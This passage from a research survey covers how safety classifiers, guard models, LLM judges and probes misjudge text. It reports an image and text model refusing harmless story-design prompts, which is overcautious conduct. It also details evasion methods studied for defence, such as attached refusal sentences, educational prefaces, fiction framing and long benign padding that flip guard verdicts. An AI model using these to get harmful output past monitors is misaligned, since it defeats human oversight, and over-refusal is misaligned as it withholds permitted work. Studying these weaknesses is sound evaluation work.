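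*SoK* (2023), a review of misinformation detection, retested a published classifier trained on the same collection. The researchers took a set of articles from Reuters and another from *The New York Times*, and edited half the articles in each to make them untrue. The classifier could not tell true articles from untrue ones in either set; its accuracy was about 50%. It called fewer articles true in the Reuters set than in the *Times* set. House style therefore seemed to affect its verdicts, but not in the direction its training on Reuters would suggest.

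Restyling an article tests this more directly. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) used a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. All 13 detectors tested got worse on all three datasets, with F1 scores falling by 3 to 38 points. The size of the drop depended as much on the dataset as on the model. DeBERTa lost 3 points on celebrity news but 30 on a collection of articles from unreliable and mainstream outlets.

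Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, created a spurious correlation by rewriting articles so that a formal or informal tone went with one label in training and the other in testing. Across 16 datasets, DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model must have relied on tone for nearly all its verdicts. Human reviewers confirmed that the rewriting had mostly not changed whether the articles were true.

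The accuracy of language models that were prompted but not trained on these articles barely changed. Llama 3's fell from an already low 58.8% to 56.4%. Yet prompted models were among the worst affected in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. A likely reason is that the link between tone and truth in Wan and colleagues' test existed only in training data that the prompted models never saw, but they could already have associated CNN's style with reliable news.

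Style does not explain every difference between genres. Lai asked four language models to classify real articles from a collection of mostly celebrity news. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear gap between the two genres.

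Lai then used a language model to rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as hard news. DeepSeek called 10% of them fake both before and after, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. The two models' explanations for 85 wrong verdicts suggest that the new style made so little difference because the subject stayed the same. In 29 cases, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. In 21, it treated entertainment journalism as unreliable in itself, and in six it did both.

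### Harmless stories that look dangerous

Genre can also raise a score, because violence is common in some harmless genres. *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of people's preferences in interactive stories, screened 3,982 generated passages with Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft filter. The filter gave 28.7% of them a violence score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers attributed these scores to ordinary tropes such as science-fiction combat, and they approved all the content after reading it. Whether the scores count as errors depends on the threshold. A platform that blocked everything above 0 would lose more than a quarter of the passages, while one that blocked only scores above 2 would keep them.

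*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports outright refusals. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts that its safeguards classed as harmful cyber content, and repeated attempts did not help. Some other refusals ended on a second attempt, and others only when the testers said the content was fictitious. This was true, so a model could reasonably take it into account, but someone with a harmful request could say the same.

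### When a policy exempts a genre

Some policies require a classifier's operator to consider genre. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, bars erotica and extreme gore but makes exceptions for "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" that call for such material (OpenAI, 2025). For detailed, actionable instructions for causing harm, however, "there is no exception for informational or historical questions".

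Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is broader. It allows exceptions based on "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms. Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also mentions journalistic uses, though the word "journalistic" does not appear in the policy.

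YouTube considers exceptions for the same four kinds of content, which it abbreviates to EDSA. It decides case by case and warns creators that adding context "doesn't guarantee that it will get an EDSA exception". Naidu (2025) reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that in December 2025 the company expanded its criteria in several policies, including those on hate speech and misinformation.

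YouTube first checks whether content breaks a rule, and only then whether an exception applies. If a classifier instead combines harm and genre in one score, signs that a text is a story can offset any kind of harm, including kinds for which the policy has no exception. Making the two decisions separately, in YouTube's order, would prevent this.

An invented example shows how to decide whether genre should change a verdict. Suppose a quiz website bans posts that reveal answers to the coming week's quiz, but exempts fiction. Someone posts: "Chapter Two. The lighthouse keeper lit her lamp and read the parrot the answers to Thursday's quiz: Lisbon, seven, the tuba."

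The policy names the genre, so the marks of fiction are relevant. If the website exempted only reviews, a classifier would be wrong to let the post through because of its chapter heading.

The post may claim a genre it doesn't belong to. It has a heading, a character and a parrot, but the only event is someone reading out the answers. The heading alone is weak evidence because anyone can add one, but a moderator could check whether the other chapters exist. Such claims can mislead classifiers, as a preface that presented harmful replies as educational misled Llama Guard 4.

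The fiction exemption should depend mainly on whether the harmful part would still work outside the story. Even if the chapter came from a real novel, a reader could copy the three answers onto Thursday's answer sheet and win. The fiction does not reduce the harm, so the exemption should not protect the post unless the website meant to allow real answers in fiction. If the quiz existed only in the story, readers could not use the answers, and the post should stay up.

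This last question works best for information that someone could use. With gore or insults, the harm usually comes from the depiction itself, so the purpose and setting matter more. OpenAI's policy similarly makes exceptions for gore in suitable contexts but none for actionable instructions.

By this test, a judge that misses a harmful reply because it was rewritten as a story is wrong if the story still gives usable help and the policy doesn't exempt it. In the human check by Eiras and colleagues, annotators labelled the stories harmful too, which supports treating the judges' new misses as errors. An operator whose policy exempted all fiction might label some of these stories differently.

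A judge may fail to apply an exemption written into its instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered safety policies. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral mentions of sensitive subjects as unsafe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

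The judges could often follow unfamiliar rules when these did not conflict with their safety training. Most made no mistakes under an absurd policy in which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts.

Alloula and colleagues note that accurate journalism has to describe violence and drug use that a general chatbot might restrict, but they did not test an exemption for a genre. If a newspaper told its judge to allow such reports, the judge might still flag them.

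## Apologies, disclaimers and unrelated text

Adding boilerplate to a text can change a classifier's verdict even when the original wording stays the same. Researchers can compare the same text with and without the boilerplate, so its effect is easier to measure than that of genre. Explaining why the verdict changed is harder, because added text can affect a score in several ways.

### How added text changes a score

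Added text can contain features that a classifier has learned to associate with a label, dilute the harmful part of a message, or change what the message asserts. Suppose someone breaks the rules of the quiz website in the earlier example by posting next week's answers, and includes a recipe for plum jam in the same post.

Learned associations work here as they did for author's notes in the naive Bayes example. If recipes were nearly always harmless in the training data, words such as "simmer" and "sugar" would lower the score. Words equally common in both classes would not affect it, no matter how many there were.

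Neutral words can still lower the score if a classifier averages token scores instead of adding them. Suppose the answers take up 20 tokens that score 5 each, the recipe's tokens score 0, and the classifier flags any post with an average above 1. The answers alone average 5. With 30 tokens of recipe the average is 2, and with 180 tokens it is 0.5, so the longer post passes even though its answers score the same.

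The poster could also add a sentence saying that these are last week's answers. If that is true, the post is harmless and the verdict should change, but a classifier that sees only the text may be unable to verify it. Other assertions, such as "I would never reveal the answers" followed by a list of them, make no difference to the harm.

One sentence can change the verdict in more than one of these ways, so experimenters compare it with control text. A neutral sentence dilutes the harmful part as much as an apology of the same length, so any further effect of the apology must come from its meaning or from what the classifier has learned to associate with it.

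### Innocent words in spam and hateful comments

Spammers were adding innocent words to their emails to get past filters long before guard models existed. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many added words would let half of the blocked spam through. They trained two filters, a naive Bayes model and a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled, and set each filter to block 10% of legitimate email.

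Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers had already padded their messages with them and the filters had learned to count them as evidence of spam. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam made a message look less like spam. With the best word lists, adding 112 words was enough to get spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 past a logistic regression filter. If the spammer could also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

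Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered email, but it was easier to fool with test messages. Its weights were more extreme, so a single word could offset 63% of the margin by which a typical blocked message exceeded the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Retraining on altered spam restored the accuracy of both filters, which helps as long as the owner can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

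Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested seven hate speech classifiers by adding between 10 and 50 random words to the end of each hateful comment and measuring the F1 score for the hateful class. For one neural network trained on tweets, adding common English words lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.27, while adding words typical of the harmless tweets in its training data lowered it to 0.15. The amount of added text was similar in both cases, so the larger drop probably came from what the network had learned about those words.

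Adding ordinary words to hateful tweets barely changed one classifier's score, which was 0.50 before and at least 0.45 after. The classifier sorted tweets into hateful, merely offensive and ordinary. About three-quarters of the tweets in its dataset were merely offensive, but ordinary words are poor evidence for that class, so adding them did not move hateful tweets into it.

The paper's title comes from another test, which added one word, "love", and changed the comment's spacing. The scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or below. But changing the spacing alone had almost the same effect, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of friendly vocabulary.

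Gröndahl and colleagues argue that hate speech detection differs from many other classification tasks because its two classes are not symmetrical. A hateful sentence makes an otherwise harmless comment hateful, but adding a harmless sentence to a hateful comment need not make it harmless. A classifier that adds or averages all the evidence does not account for this difference.

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a spam filter built around the same asymmetry. The filter divided each email into parts and classified the email as spam if any part looked like spam, so that legitimate text elsewhere in the email would not hide it. In an earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues, four filters were up to 98% accurate on ordinary email, but only 50% to 75% accurate on spam mixed with pieces of legitimate messages.

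Judging the parts separately can also go wrong, because added text sometimes changes the meaning of the rest. If someone writes "My neighbour sent me this and I have told the police" above a quoted threat, the message is a report of a threat, but a filter applied only to the quotation would flag the victim for making one.

### Averaging over long inputs

Dilution matters most when the harmful part is a small fraction of a long text. A linear probe, for example, computes a score for each token and averages the scores. If a harmful passage takes up m of a text's n tokens and averages s, and the other tokens average r, the overall score is

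r + (m/n)(s − r)

As n grows, m/n shrinks and the score approaches r, the score of the harmless part. The harmful passage then has almost no effect on the score, even if it is as blatant as before.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They tried replacing the average score with the maximum over either single tokens or ten-token windows. Extra harmless text cannot lower the maximum, but it can raise it, because a longer text has more places where a harmless phrase might happen to score highly.

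Attention can have an effect similar to averaging, although guard models do not take a simple average. Attention is how a language model combines information from different tokens. Many small units called attention heads do this, and each has a fixed total weight to divide among the tokens. Suppose a head gives each of 50 harmful tokens 20 times as much weight as a filler token. The harmful tokens together receive 83% of the weight when there are 200 filler tokens, but 3% when there are 30,000.

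In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution in 13 guard models, testing two of them in both strict and loose modes. They placed short harmful texts inside passages from Wikipedia, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The share of harmless texts that the guards passed fell by only about one percentage point on average.

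To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the same number of words with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%. Length alone lowered recall by about 18 points, compared with 51 points when the extra text was harmless. The remaining difference may not be entirely due to dilution. The harmless text came only from Wikipedia passages that a set of guards had all classified as safe, so classifiers may also have learned to associate such text with safety.

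The drop in recall varied widely between guards. Recall fell from 84% to 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard and from 66% to 14.5% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero, but about 40% of its outputs at the longest length were not valid verdicts and were counted as errors.

Internal measurements from six of the guards supported the dilution account. The share of attention on the harmful text was three to five times lower at the longest length than at the shortest, and the gap between the guards' "unsafe" and "safe" scores narrowed. Recall rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers kept only the harmful part of the input. It fell to 24% when they kept an equal amount of random filler instead, so shortening the input was not enough by itself to raise recall.

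Dilution on this scale takes a lot of text. WildGuard still caught 76% of the harmful texts at 1,000 words. A one-sentence apology hardly changes the harmful share of a reply several paragraphs long, so if it reverses the verdict, the cause must be something other than dilution.

### Refusals attached to harmful replies

A single refusal sentence can have a large effect on some guards, which may be because almost all refusals in their training data are labelled harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports an audit of WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Of the dataset's 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training dataset for the guard GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

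These labels can be correct, since a reply that only refuses is harmless. But dataset builders often get their harmless replies from models trained to refuse and their harmful ones from models without that training, so the data contains few or no replies that refuse and then help anyway. A guard trained on such data can learn that any reply containing a refusal is safe.

A naive Bayes classifier would give a refusal a very large weight. In GR-Train, refusals make up 0.55% of the harmful replies to harmful prompts and 87% of the harmless ones, so a refusal would change the log-odds of harm by ln(0.0055/0.87), or about −5.1. That would lower a 99% probability of harm to 39%.

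The researchers tested nine guards on 282 harmful replies from WildGuardTest, the matching test set. They added three refusal sentences, one at a time, to the start of each reply and left the rest unchanged. A reply counted as flipped if at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. They did the same with three control sentences.

Their percentages are shares of all harmful replies, including those the guard had already missed. The last column below divides them by recall to give the share of correct verdicts that flipped.

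| Guard | Training data | Recall before | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control | Share of correct verdicts flipped by a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 29% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% | 28% |
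| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 8% |

More than half of WildGuard's correct verdicts flipped. One sentence, an apology followed by a refusal, was enough to produce the full 37.7%.

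Three control sentences tested simpler explanations. One stated that Paris is the capital of France, which checked whether any added sentence would change the verdict. Another said that the topic involved safety considerations, which checked whether safety vocabulary had an effect. The third introduced the requested information, as a chatbot might when it complies. None of them changed WildGuard's verdict on more than 0.7% of the replies, so its errors depended on the refusal.

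Refusals later in a reply also changed verdicts. A refusal in the middle flipped WildGuard's verdict on 18.9% of the replies, and one at the end flipped it on 19.6%. On a second test set, the figure was between 54% and 60% whether the refusal was at the start, middle or end. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

A more complete refusal had a stronger effect on WildGuard. An apology alone flipped the verdict on 7.1% of the replies, an apology with an unfinished refusal flipped 16.0%, and the full sentence flipped 37.7%. The closing words alone flipped none. A classifier that added a fixed weight for each word would have trouble producing this pattern, because the closing words mattered only after the opening ones. WildGuard seems to have responded to the meaning of the whole phrase, which becomes clearer as the refusal becomes more complete.

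Familiar wording may also contribute. The researchers took their main refusal sentences from the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix, so a more complete version was also closer to WildGuard's training data. Another complete refusal, with less familiar wording, flipped only 7.1% of the replies for WildGuard. But for the smaller GuardReasoner, that sentence flipped more replies than any of the three main ones.

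Only the refusals asserted that the model would not help, so the controls cannot show whether a guard reacted to that assertion or relied on a learned association. WildGuard also classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and this verdict did not change in 38% of the cases where a refusal sentence flipped its verdict on harm. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 81%. The guards were therefore not simply mistaking harmful replies for refusals. The researchers also found that suppressing some internal components greatly reduced the flips without much loss in recognising real refusals.

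The two guards trained on Aegis2 data changed their verdicts barely more often for refusals than for controls. Safe replies in that dataset are more varied, so a guard that relied only on refusals would misclassify many of them. Training therefore has to reduce the error by using other features, such as the content of the reply.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and nobody trained the same guard on both kinds of data. Qwen3Guard 8B was nearly as resistant, and its developers have not disclosed the mix of replies in its training data.

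### Nine additions and eight judges

Safety judges can have similar weaknesses, though these vary from judge to judge. Zhou and colleagues tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. One judge was a keyword rule, and two were GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts. Six of the nine fixed additions could make a harmful reply seem safer, and the other three could make a refusal seem dangerous.

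Zhou and colleagues had judges score the original replies three times and measured each judge's noise floor as the share of replies that did not get the same verdict each time. They could not do this for Llama Guard 4, so they estimated its noise floor from repeated scores of the altered replies.

The largest effect on a language model came from adding a brief refusal and a phrase that presented the rest of the reply as hypothetical. With the general grading prompt, GPT-4o-mini had correctly judged 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. Adding this text changed 58 of those verdicts to safe, a flip rate of 19.9%. Two other verdicts changed from safe to unsafe.

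McNemar's test measures how likely such a split would be by chance. It uses only the 60 replies whose verdicts changed, leaving out the 240 whose verdicts stayed the same. If the addition had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 58 to 2 would be about 3 in 10¹⁵. Zhou and colleagues tested nine additions on each judge, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was still highly significant.

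Most of the other judges barely moved:

| Judge | Noise floor | Refusal, then harmful reply | Educational preface | Remark about ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

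The educational preface, a claim that the material was for a university course, flipped 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts. Rerunning the judge helped little, since 11.9% flipped on all three attempts. GPT-4o-mini was less consistent. Its verdicts varied between runs on 10% of the replies that began with a refusal, but the flip rate was still 18.2% when Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts.

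Additions that make a claim had the two largest effects. On average, they flipped 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 5.3% of Llama Guard 4's, about three times as many as additions that changed only the tone. The objection that a new claim changes the content doesn't apply to the tone-only results, but those results are weaker evidence. The remark about ethics moved 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts towards safe and five towards unsafe, a split that could be due to chance.

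Most of the flips from claims also appear to be errors. Two people checked a sample of 145 original and altered replies and found the content unchanged in every case. They confirmed that 90 of the 100 flips in the sample were mistakes by the judge. The other ten replies contained usable harmful content, but the benchmark had labelled them as refusals. One annotator was an author of the paper, and the other checked only 40 items. A stricter grading prompt removed most of the refusal's effect on GPT-4o-mini, so the model could recognise the harmful content despite the refusal.

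Disclaimers sometimes made a judge stricter. With a disclaimer added, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies that it had missed before and missed no new ones. A closing warning had the same effect on 16 replies for Llama Guard 4. Boilerplate does not always push a verdict towards safe, because a statement that something is dangerous can be evidence that it is.

Refusals were much harder to disguise as harmful replies. No language model had a flip rate above 2.3% for any of the three additions to refusals. The keyword rule, however, had judged 287 refusals correctly, and it called all of them unsafe when they began with an offer of the requested information.

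Whether the verdict flipped also depended on the subject. The refusal misled GPT-4o-mini on 13 of 28 replies containing disinformation, but on none of the 17 about malware. Llama Guard 4 also made no errors on malware replies with the educational preface. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an added sentence blends in with prose more easily than with code. Most of the general chat models they used as judges were small or mid-sized, and all the replies came from older models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current judges.

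### Apologies, citations and length in direct comparisons

Some evaluations ask a judge which of two replies is safer instead of scoring each one alone. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 such judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to safety-related prompts. They added an opening apology, a made-up source or a closing offer of further help, reworded replies at greater length without changing the meaning, and swapped the order of the two replies.

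In the researchers' first test, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of it, and the right answer was a tie. The score was the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage the original won. In the second test, the judge compared replies from two models. The researchers altered all the replies from one model and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

| Change | Preference for the altered copy, lowest to highest judge | Change in a model's win rate, lowest to highest judge |
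|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Made-up source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Order (positive means the first reply gained) | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 points. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference, at 97 points, while Command R preferred the copy without the apology. The effect was much smaller in the second test because the two replies usually differed in other ways that could decide the verdict. The 97-point figure therefore measures how GPT-4 Turbo broke ties, not how often an apology would mislead it in practice.

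Length had little effect, although earlier research on general quality found that judges preferred longer answers. In some of that research, the longer answers may also have contained more information. The rewording here was meant to add no information, and most judges that reacted to it preferred the shorter version.

Judges tended to mark down replies with a made-up source. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count this as a bias because they treat the source as irrelevant to safety, but some of the replies contained misinformation. A false source can make a false claim more persuasive, so a judge could reasonably rate that version less safe.

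Agreement with human annotators did not show which judges were vulnerable to apologies. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 68% of the pairs and preferred the apologetic copy by 83 points, while Command R Plus agreed on 62% and had almost no preference. If most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by favoring replies that apologize.

### What these errors do to published safety scores

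A published safety score usually depends on thousands of automatic verdicts. Random errors in those verdicts largely cancel out. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran it again, but the win rates changed by only half a percentage point. A bias towards apologies does not cancel out, because it favours whichever model apologises more.

Suppose two models each give harmful replies to 40% of test prompts. One of them begins half of its harmful replies with a stock refusal, and the judge wrongly marks 20% of those as harmless. Its measured rate of harmful replies would be 36%, four points lower than the other model's, although the two are equally harmful. A larger test set would make the false difference look more certain.

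The same problem affects comparisons between papers. If two teams score their defences with different judges, and an educational preface can mislead only one of those judges, the difference between their results may come from the judges. Using a panel of judges can reduce the bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges, two of which had opposite preferences about order. The majority vote was less biased than most single judges, but it was still sensitive to apologies and to the order of the replies.

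It is not known how often such errors have changed the order of models in a published ranking. Zhou and colleagues looked for reversals among the four models in their data and could not confirm any. Even before any text was added, different judges ranked different models as the safest. For six of the seven judges built on language models, the top model also depended on which replies were sampled, and the same model stayed first in only 39% to 85% of random resamples.

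## How cues are represented inside the classifier

A paired edit can show that a cue changes a classifier's verdict, but not how. To study how, researchers have read the classifier's activations, altered them, and switched off parts of the model. Their results help distinguish a classifier that lacks the information it needs from one that has it but relies on something else.

### Activations, directions and steering

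A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed list of the same length. Researchers measure how far a text lies along a direction by taking a weighted sum of its activations, as a linear probe does, with the direction's numbers as the weights.

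A simple way to find a harm direction is to average the activations of harmful texts, do the same for harmless texts, and subtract one average from the other. The result reflects everything that differed between the two sets on average, including their wording.

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first depends on the content of a request and the second on how bluntly it is worded. The harmful examples average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (0, 0). The difference between these averages, scaled to length 1, is the harm direction, (0.8, 0.6). It overlaps with the wording direction, (0, 1), because the harmful examples were blunter on average.

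A classifier flags any text whose reading on the harm direction is above 4. A blunt harmful request at (4, 3) has a reading of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, so the classifier flags it. An indirect version of the same request at (4, 0) has a reading of 3.2, so it passes.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing the text. Adding three units of the wording direction moves the indirect request from (4, 0) to (4, 3), and the classifier now flags it.

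A researcher can also remove the overlap with the harm direction before steering. Subtracting the part of (0, 1) that lies along the harm direction, and scaling the rest to a length of 1, gives (−0.6, 0.8). Adding three units of this moves the indirect request to (2.2, 2.4), where its harm reading is still 3.2. A classifier that used only the harm reading would not change its verdict, so if a real classifier does, it must be using something besides the harm direction.

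### Steering a guard towards blunter wording

Karne ran these tests on Qwen3Guard, using the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Without steering, the guard flagged 26% of them. To find the wording direction, Karne subtracted the guard's activations for the indirect version of each request from its activations for the blunt version, then averaged the differences over half of the requests. The steering tests used the other half.

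Karne added the direction to every token of the prompt at eight of the guard's layers. A strength of 1 matched the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions of a request. For comparison, Karne also steered with the same direction after removing its overlap with the harm direction, with a wording direction learned from 450 harmless prompts, and with random directions. All the pushes were the same size at a given strength. The guard flagged these shares of the requests:

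| Strength | Indirect-to-blunt direction | Harm direction removed | Learned from harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the guard was not simply reacting to disturbed activations. The most informative comparison is the direction learned from harmless prompts, which raised the flag rate to 96% at full strength. Both versions of those prompts were harmless, so this direction represents a change in wording.

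It also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, calculated from ordinary prompts, compared with 3.3 for the direction learned from harmful requests. The guard's harm direction, like the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the example, therefore responds to blunt wording even when the request is harmless.

That overlap explains only part of the effect. With the harm direction removed, steering at full strength still raised the flag rate to 85%, though it barely changed the harm reading. The harm reading is also a poor substitute for the guard's verdict. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it would catch 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, half as many as the guard.

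These results are good evidence that activations related to bluntness affect Qwen3Guard's verdict, but the guard may also represent harm separately. A model can spread information about harm over several directions, and subtracting averages finds only one of them, so some of the 85% could come from harm information that Karne did not remove. All the steered requests were harmful, so the flag rates do not measure how often the same push would cause false alarms.

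Steering can also put a model into states that no real text would produce. At a strength of 2, random pushes lowered the flag rate to 7%, which suggests they were damaging the guard. They did no such damage at the strengths in the table. Karne also changed eight layers at once and did not test them separately.

The evidence from other models is less direct because Karne did not steer them. Harm readings inside Llama Guard 3 and Gemma also fell as the wording became softer. In Gemma, they fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version of a request, which it refused, and a softer version that it answered. These results show that the readings correlate with wording, but not whether they affect the verdict.

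### Probes that flagged texts after the harm was gone

An activation probe could have a similar weakness, since it learns its own direction from labelled examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Its input was the last layer's activations at the final token of the prompt.

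The researchers trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless texts, with at most 500 texts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out texts from the same two collections. The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and one of two harmful collections. When tested on new sources, these probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

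Such a large drop suggested that the probes had learned something specific to their training collections. A naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on texts from familiar collections, so surface features were enough to do well there.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The correct label changed from malicious to harmless, so a probe that responded to harm should have changed its verdict.

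Across three language models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes still classified most of the altered texts as malicious, correctly passing only 8% to 37%. Accuracy was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the original requests.

GPT-4o then rephrased the altered texts to change their structure, without making them harmful again. Accuracy recovered, as these results for probes trained with Alpaca show:

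| Language model | Collection | Original requests | Harm removed | Harm removed, then rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

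Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned the format of the instructions in the harmful collections. They also found that the probes relied on trigger words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarmingly worded prompts.

Other designs did not solve the problem. Probes that read the first or middle layer and probes on models without safety training also did badly on new collections. Logistic regression and a small neural network, tested on Gemma, were only 23% to 30% accurate on the texts with the harm removed.

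The recovery after rephrasing may overstate the role of instruction format. Swapping words while keeping the grammar can produce odd sentences, and rephrasing probably made them sound more natural as well as changing their structure. The harmful and harmless training texts also came from different collections, so the probes could easily learn a shortcut. The experiment shows what probes learn from this kind of data, which is common in the field, but probes trained on other data might learn something better.

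### Whether the activations contain a better signal

Wang and colleagues argued that the language models understood harm but the probes failed to use that understanding. When they asked three of the models directly whether texts were safe, the answers were 96.5% to 100% accurate. But this test used ordinary texts from four of the collections, where a shortcut based on format could also produce correct answers. They did not report the models' answers for the texts with the harm removed, which would have tested the argument better.

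Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, set a harder test by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. A request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation, for example, use much of the same vocabulary. Schwarz trained a probe on each of five language models using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then tested the probes on 70 of these pairs.

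The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad test data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes caught 94% to 100% of those in the pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher, but harmless requests on one topic often scored higher than harmful requests on another, so no single threshold worked well.

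These probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, far fewer than the probes of Wang and colleagues did. Reliance on trigger words therefore varies with how a probe is built and where its threshold is set. A low false-positive rate on XSTest is weak evidence that a probe will not flag harmless work on a dangerous subject, because many XSTest prompts use an alarming word about something innocent, while the prompts in Schwarz's pairs concern the dangerous subject itself.

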